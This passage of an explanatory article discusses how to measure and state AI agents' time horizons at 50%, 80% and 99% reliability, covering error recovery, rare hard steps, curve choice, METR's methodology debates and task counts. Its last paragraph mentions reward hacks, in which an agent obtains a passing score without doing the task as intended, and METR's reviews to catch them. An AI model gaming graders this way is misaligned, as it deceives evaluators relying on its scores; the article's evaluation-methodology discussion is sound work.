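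Comparing tasks within a category removes a large source of unequal difficulty. Claude Fable 5.1, the best assistant tested, succeeded on 85% of tasks that required a decision but only 20% of those that required step-by-step guidance, and a pooled curve would mix the two. Tasks within a category still differ in more than length, however. For example, a longer clean-up may also involve more dangerous chemicals. The published curves also rescale length so that the shortest task in each category is at 0 and the longest is at 1. This removes the ratios between task lengths, which are needed to compare the curves with an exponential.

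### Telling three causes apart

When the same task is tested at several lengths, its success curve can depart from an exponential because some steps are harder than others, the agent gets worse as it goes on, or the agent recovers from errors. The next table shows how each cause could change the results for an agent that completes a 10-step version 90% of the time.

| Cause | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
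|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant hazard) | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| One hard step, at step 30, that succeeds half the time | 90% | 81% | 33% | 22% |
| Worsening accuracy (k = 1.5) | 90% | 74% | 43% | 9% |
| Recovery from errors | 90% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

In the last row, an agent that is on course has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and then a 25% chance of correcting it at each later step. Only 9% of 80-step runs contain no error, but 89% end correctly because nearly all the early errors have been corrected by then. As runs get longer, the success rate levels off at r/(q + r), where q is the chance of an error at each step and r is the chance of correcting it.

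Recovery is less complete if some errors become permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model in which a run is on course, in error but recoverable, or failed. Suppose a run on course has a 3% chance per step of going into error, and a run in error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without recovery, about 11% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If a run in error also has a 50% chance per step of getting back on course, that share rises to 77%. The hazard starts at zero, because a run must go into error before it can fail, and then rises to a steady level. An evaluator looking only at the early steps could mistake this rise for worsening accuracy.

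Success rates alone can't separate the causes. A task whose steps become steadily harder would give the same figures as an agent that becomes steadily worse. An evaluator needs to change one thing at a time:

1. Build nested versions of one task, with 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, each beginning in the same way. Run each version many times and compare the short versions with the openings of the long ones, which tests the prefix assumption.
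2. Where the work allows, change the order of the steps. If failures move with a particular step, that step is hard. If they stay near the end whatever steps are there, the agent is getting worse.
3. Start some runs at step 41 from a correct state but with little or no history. If the agent does better on steps 41 to 80 than in a full run that was also correct up to that point, the accumulated history is to blame.
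4. Insert an error into some runs and leave matched runs unchanged. Record whether the agent repairs it and how well it does on later steps that don't depend on it.

Inserting the error at different steps is also informative. If the agent can recover, an error at step 10 should do less harm than one at step 75, because the agent has more time to repair it. If errors make further errors more likely, the earlier error may do more harm.

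The fourth test requires scoring new mistakes separately from the effects of old ones. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, calls a turn a cascade error when the agent works correctly from a wrong earlier result. Cascade errors were the largest category of failure specific to long tasks. Counting each one as a new mistake would make the agent seem to get worse even if its chance of making a new mistake stayed constant.

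Recovery varies widely between settings. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks. The typical recovery took two steps, but the slowest took 48. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps on tasks that required many tool calls. Both figures come from the agents' own errors, which may be harder to notice than inserted ones because whatever misled the agent the first time is often still there. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) found that models with longer correct chains of work weren't always better at recovering, so measuring chain length doesn't replace testing recovery directly.

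Long versions of the task are the most informative. In the table, worsening accuracy differs from a constant hazard by only seven points at 20 steps. An evaluator who already knew the 10-step rate precisely would need about 280 runs to detect that gap reliably. At 80 steps the gap is 34 points, and about 13 runs would be enough. Repeated runs should also vary by chance. When Serval set the temperature to zero and reloaded the model before each run, repeats of the same ledger gave the same number of errors, so these repeats can't show how often a step would fail under ordinary sampling.

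### Rare hard steps

Artificial tasks with uniform steps are good for detecting worsening accuracy because they remove most other causes of failure. That uniformity also makes them poor predictors of performance on tasks where a few hard steps decide the outcome. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, which implies an average error rate of about one in 10,000 per number. Yet the same model failed every run on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. Reliable addition doesn't help an agent that can't work out how to fix a bug. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real work.

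Uniform tasks can also introduce a difficulty that real work lacks. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested models on copying strings built by repeating a shorter string and making random changes. Accuracy fell as the number of repeats rose, although the total length stayed the same. A model may lose its place among many similar passages, which is less likely in a job whose steps are all different.

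Lengthening a real task can bring back the hard steps, but one task isn't enough to estimate how often they occur. If one step in 200 is hard, 82% of 40-step tasks contain no hard step. An evaluator who extended one such task from 10 steps to 40 would probably see only the slow decline from routine errors. Fifty different tasks, each extended to 40 steps, would contain about ten hard steps in total, which is enough for a rough estimate.

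## Stating a horizon at 80% or 99% reliability

Rare hard steps matter most to people who need an agent to get a job right nearly every time. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to check for. A 50% horizon is little help with such tasks, but horizons at 80% and especially 99% depend much more on how unequal the tasks are, and on assumptions that can't be tested with current data.

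### How a few hard tasks shorten the 99% horizon

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a half-life of ten hours on every task. Now suppose instead that 5% of the tasks at each length are harder, with a half-life of ten minutes.

| Success rate | Horizon if all tasks are alike | Horizon if 5% are hard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 9.3 hours | 7% |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 23% |
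| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 73% |

The hard tasks barely change the 50% horizon but cut the 99% horizon by almost three quarters. Among 2.3-minute tasks, they make up 5% of the total but 75% of the failures.

On very short tasks, the pooled failure rate is roughly the average hazard multiplied by the task length, so a few tasks with high hazards can raise it a lot. Here the hard tasks raise the average hazard from 7% to 27% per hour. When tasks are long, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, but this lowers its average success rate by at most five percentage points.

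The shape of the fitted curve therefore matters more at higher success rates. The last column of the next table applies each curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.32 | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 0.25 | 1/99 | 7 minutes |
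| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 37 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 0.10 | 1/2,120 | 20 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three and the 99% horizons by a factor of about thirty. Ord pointed out that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as the one from the fitted log-logistic curve, and that we can't determine from the data which curve is right. Two curves can have the same 50% and 80% horizons but different 99% horizons. For example, a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.73 has the same 80% ratio as the Weibull curve in the table, but its 99% horizon is more than twice as long.

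### Reading 99% off a fitted curve

Once METR has fitted a curve to a model's results, anyone can calculate a horizon for any success rate p. The statistician Alexander Barry gives the formula in METR's note on modelling assumptions:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% imply a 99% horizon of 19 seconds.

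A horizon at 80% or 99% reliability depends heavily on results from much longer tasks, because two parameters determine the whole curve. Kwa warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at the long tasks it completes 20% of the time. The effect is stronger at 99%. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The log-logistic curve through those points has a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. If a new version succeeds on 40% of the four-hour tasks and does equally well on the 15-minute ones, its 99% horizon drops to 6 seconds.

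Failures on very easy tasks also have a large effect on the 99% horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, as in Barry's test, that horizon would be roughly five minutes instead of 19 seconds.

An agent may fail a small share of tasks however short they are. Barry tested this by multiplying the log-logistic curve's success rate by 0.995, after seeing research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. With this ceiling and a slope of 1, the 99% horizon is half as long as without it, and no horizon above 99.5% exists. A ceiling of 0.99 would eliminate the 99% horizon. Yet the curves with and without the 0.995 ceiling predicted results on held-out task families about equally well.

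### Typical and marginal horizons

A horizon also depends on which task of a given length it refers to. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) defines two versions. The typical horizon is the length at which an agent reaches the stated success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it reaches that rate on a randomly chosen task of that length.

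Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, and its log odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. Also suppose that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 in log odds. The agent then completes 88% of one-hour tasks that are one standard deviation easier than average and 12% of those one standard deviation harder.

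A success rate of 80% corresponds to log odds of 1.39. Reaching it on a typical task requires halving the length 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 times, so the typical 80% horizon is 0.20 hours, or 12 minutes.

On a random 12-minute task, however, the agent succeeds only about 70% of the time, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. A task one standard deviation easier than average has a 97% success rate, 17 points above the typical task, while a task one standard deviation harder has a 35% success rate, 45 points below it. For the average to reach 80%, the log odds on a typical task have to be 2.23. This requires halving the task length 3.7 times, which gives a marginal horizon of 0.08 hours, or about 5 minutes.

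| Success rate | Typical horizon | Marginal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

The two horizons agree at 50%, where easy and hard tasks balance. The typical horizon is 2.6 times as long as the other at 80% reliability and about 8 times as long at 99%. Someone who relied on the typical 99% horizon and gave the agent random 18-second tasks would see it fail 4.4% of the time, not the expected 1%.

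The marginal horizon is the right one for predicting results on a varied mix of tasks, as Moss argues. With either version, predicting how often an agent will complete one particular task still requires repeated runs of that task.

### Is METR's 80% horizon typical or marginal?

Moss re-analysed METR's data with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulty together. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, with random variation between tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model gives a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had calculated something close to the typical horizon, and that its 80% horizons were therefore about ten times too long for practical purposes.

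METR researchers disagreed in the discussion below Moss's post. They argued that METR's horizon should be closer to marginal, because METR fits its curve to every run on every task near a given length, whether easy or hard for that length, and never estimates an average difficulty. Moss conceded that the horizon isn't typical, but doubted that it is marginal either, because METR doesn't explicitly average over the spread of difficulty.

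METR's side has the better argument. Explicit averaging is needed only when a model first separates a task's difficulty from its length. A curve fitted directly to success rates already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks, to the extent that an S-shaped curve can.

Barry also estimated Opus 4.6's horizons by smoothing the success rates of tasks of similar length. This method doesn't assume a particular curve, so we can use it to check how much the S-shape distorts the result. Without a correction for errors in human times, the figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, close to the 70 minutes from METR's curve. Averaging over tasks of similar length gives a marginal estimate, so METR's 80% figure for this model can't be ten times too long for the tasks in its own suite.

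Moss's marginal figure is probably so low because researchers estimated some task lengths without timing humans. Barry's later analysis suggests that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If a researcher records an eight-hour task as a one-hour task, AI models will fail it more often than other one-hour tasks, and it will look unusually hard in Moss's model. Moss used a single measure of spread for all tasks, so bad estimates made tasks of equal length look more unequal in difficulty than they are.

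Barry had built a similar model that handles timed and estimated tasks separately and calculates horizons only for timed ones. Its marginal 80% horizons for recent leading AI models are about twice as long as METR's. Its 50% horizons are often somewhat longer too, so part of the difference may come from which tasks it includes. For the newest AI model in the discussion, Moss's marginal horizon was about 5 minutes and METR's was 42. Barry's would be about 84 minutes if it were twice METR's.

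A marginal horizon therefore requires a definition of "a task of that length". Barry means a task that takes people that long when METR times them. Moss's figure covers any task with that recorded length, even if the recorded length is a badly wrong estimate. Barry's definition is more useful for predicting an agent's performance on work of known length. If the user is guessing how long the work would take a person, the true figure will be lower, by an amount that depends on how good the guesses are.

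The choice between typical and marginal horizons also affects forecasts. Moss estimates that horizons double every 4.3 months. At that rate, the 26-fold gap between the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet equals about 20 months of progress. On Moss's exponential trend, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one.

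### How analysis choices move the 80% horizon

METR's fitting mistake affected the 80% horizon in particular. Its procedure penalised steep slopes, a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop a fit from reacting too strongly to limited data. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which put the 80% point too far from the 50% point and so generally made 80% horizons too short. It also made 50% horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. METR effectively removed the penalty in March 2026. According to Barry, 80% horizons changed most for earlier models.

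Barry then fitted several other reasonable curves. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models and raised their 80% horizons. Barry also estimates that correcting for random errors in human times should lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

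The choice of tasks can matter as much. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and leaving out those tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and its 80% horizon to about 51 minutes. Nearly all of the drop in the 50% horizon comes from a few research engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate went from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. Barry takes the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

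METR's margins of error allow for the choice of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, then fitting a log-logistic curve to each sample. These intervals don't allow for the possibility that the log-logistic curve is wrong, so an interval for a 99% horizon calculated this way would leave out one of the main sources of error.

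### Errors in human times

Errors in human times can scale all the horizons equally or change the ratios between them. If METR's testers all took twice as long as the professionals a user has in mind, every recorded task length and every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the 99% horizon would still be the same fraction of the 50% horizon. Random errors flatten the success curve, which makes that fraction smaller.

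In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the size of several such errors. METR treats the average time that successful testers take on a task as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

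METR uses only the times of successful human attempts, but a tester who gives up after three hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa explains that METR left them out because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so some of that increase may be spurious.

If better testers took on the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short compared with its times for easy ones. This bias would change the ratio between high-reliability and 50% horizons, and could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it with the public data.

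### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Many high-reliability horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that, within this range, tasks that take people longer are only slightly harder for AI, if at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes is in this range. METR's formula gives Opus 4.6 horizons of about 18 minutes at 90% reliability and 5 minutes at 95%, which are also in this range.

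Where a success curve is nearly flat, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. Suppose an agent's success rate falls only from 82% on 2-minute tasks to 78% on 30-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, but an error of two points in the measured rates could move it to either end, a 15-fold range. For the same reason, raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

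Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. All 26 AI models share one spline. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not beat the simpler log-logistic fit. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the splines were separate. They also defined the horizon marginally, as the task length at which average success over all tasks of that length equals the stated rate. Their fuller model calculates this average over the difficulties that a new task from a new family might have.

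The splines predicted held-out results better than log-logistic curves that all had the same slope on all 12 measures, including those that test the 80% horizon directly. But the improvement came mostly from models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two fits were nearly the same. The spline results are therefore good evidence about the flat stretch, but they don't establish how long current models' 99% horizons are.

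Longer tasks may have flat or steep stretches of their own. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two charts with any set of horizons. One plots each task's estimated difficulty against human time, to show both the curve and the spread around it. The other shows each model's success rate at fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

The second chart is especially useful for high reliability. In the nearly flat curve example, "about 80% success on ten-minute tasks" would be accurate to within two percentage points, while the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes. An agent that never reaches 99% at any length has no 99% horizon, but it still has a success rate at a fixed length.

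### What a sound claim states

Saying that an AI has an 80% horizon of one hour leaves out most of what someone would need to use that figure. The first missing detail is the kind of task. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, while horizons for maths were fairly similar.

Even within technical work, a horizon from a benchmark may not carry over to a company's own tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. When Naam matched the models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, the leading models have a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, while OpenAI's central estimate works out at 12 minutes.

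These ratios aren't a direct test of METR's measurements. Naam derived the long horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability, and METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The companies' tasks are also messier than METR's. Naam discusses the objection that some of them may be impossible, which would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to a tenth of its length and the 50% horizon to a little more than half.

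METR has begun to test work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an agent failed every task of one such kind, and those tasks made up 2% of the total at each length, its success rate could never exceed 98%, so it would have no 99% horizon.

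Besides the kind of task, a sound claim should state:

- whether the horizon is for a typical task or a random one, and whether the human times are measured or estimated;
- whether it allows one attempt or several, and with what budget;
- whether the evaluator observed the stated success rate at that length or calculated it from a curve fitted to other lengths;
- how much the figure changes with a different sample of tasks and a different type of curve.

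A statement of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon might be that the model succeeds 80% of the time on a single attempt at a random software task like those in METR's suite when the task takes people about 70 minutes. The statement would also include the caveats that some human times are estimates, that fitting other reasonable curves changes the figure by up to a factor of two, and that the data don't support a 99% horizon.

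### What it would take to measure a 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and time accurately. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in line with the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. That is reasonable if the success curve keeps its shape as models improve, but a user can't work out from a trend whether the 99% horizon is now ten minutes or twenty seconds.

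Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. If an agent's true success rate is 99%, it has a 5% chance of passing 300 random tasks in a row. A perfect score on 300 tasks would therefore be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 99%. A perfect score on 60 tasks would show only that it is at least 95%.

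Running a few tasks many times is no substitute for running many different tasks. Suppose 1% of tasks are impossible for the agent and it always completes the rest. Thirty tasks with ten runs each also give 300 results, but there is a 74% chance that none of the thirty is impossible, in which case the agent gets a perfect score. With 300 different tasks, that chance is 5%. The tasks also have to be diverse, because 300 variations on a few themes could miss the kind of task the agent fails.

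Covering task lengths from one second to 16 hours would take about 2,400 tasks, divided into eight bands that each span a fourfold range of lengths. METR's expanded suite has 228 tasks. Someone who needs high reliability on only one kind of short task could use a single band.

The share of broken or wrongly graded tasks would also have to be far below 1%. Kwa gives the example of a benchmark where faulty tasks make scores level off at 98%, which would make every model's 99% horizon zero. Even if a fault makes only 0.5% of tasks impossible, the measured 99% horizon of an agent with a constant hazard is halved, while its measured 50% horizon falls by less than 1%.

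Grading errors in the agent's favour lengthen the measured horizon. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, the same agent's measured 99% horizon doubles. Evaluators therefore have to check successful runs as well as failed ones. METR already searches its runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and has several people review the suspicious ones. At a 99% horizon, missing one reward hack in every hundred runs could hide every real failure.
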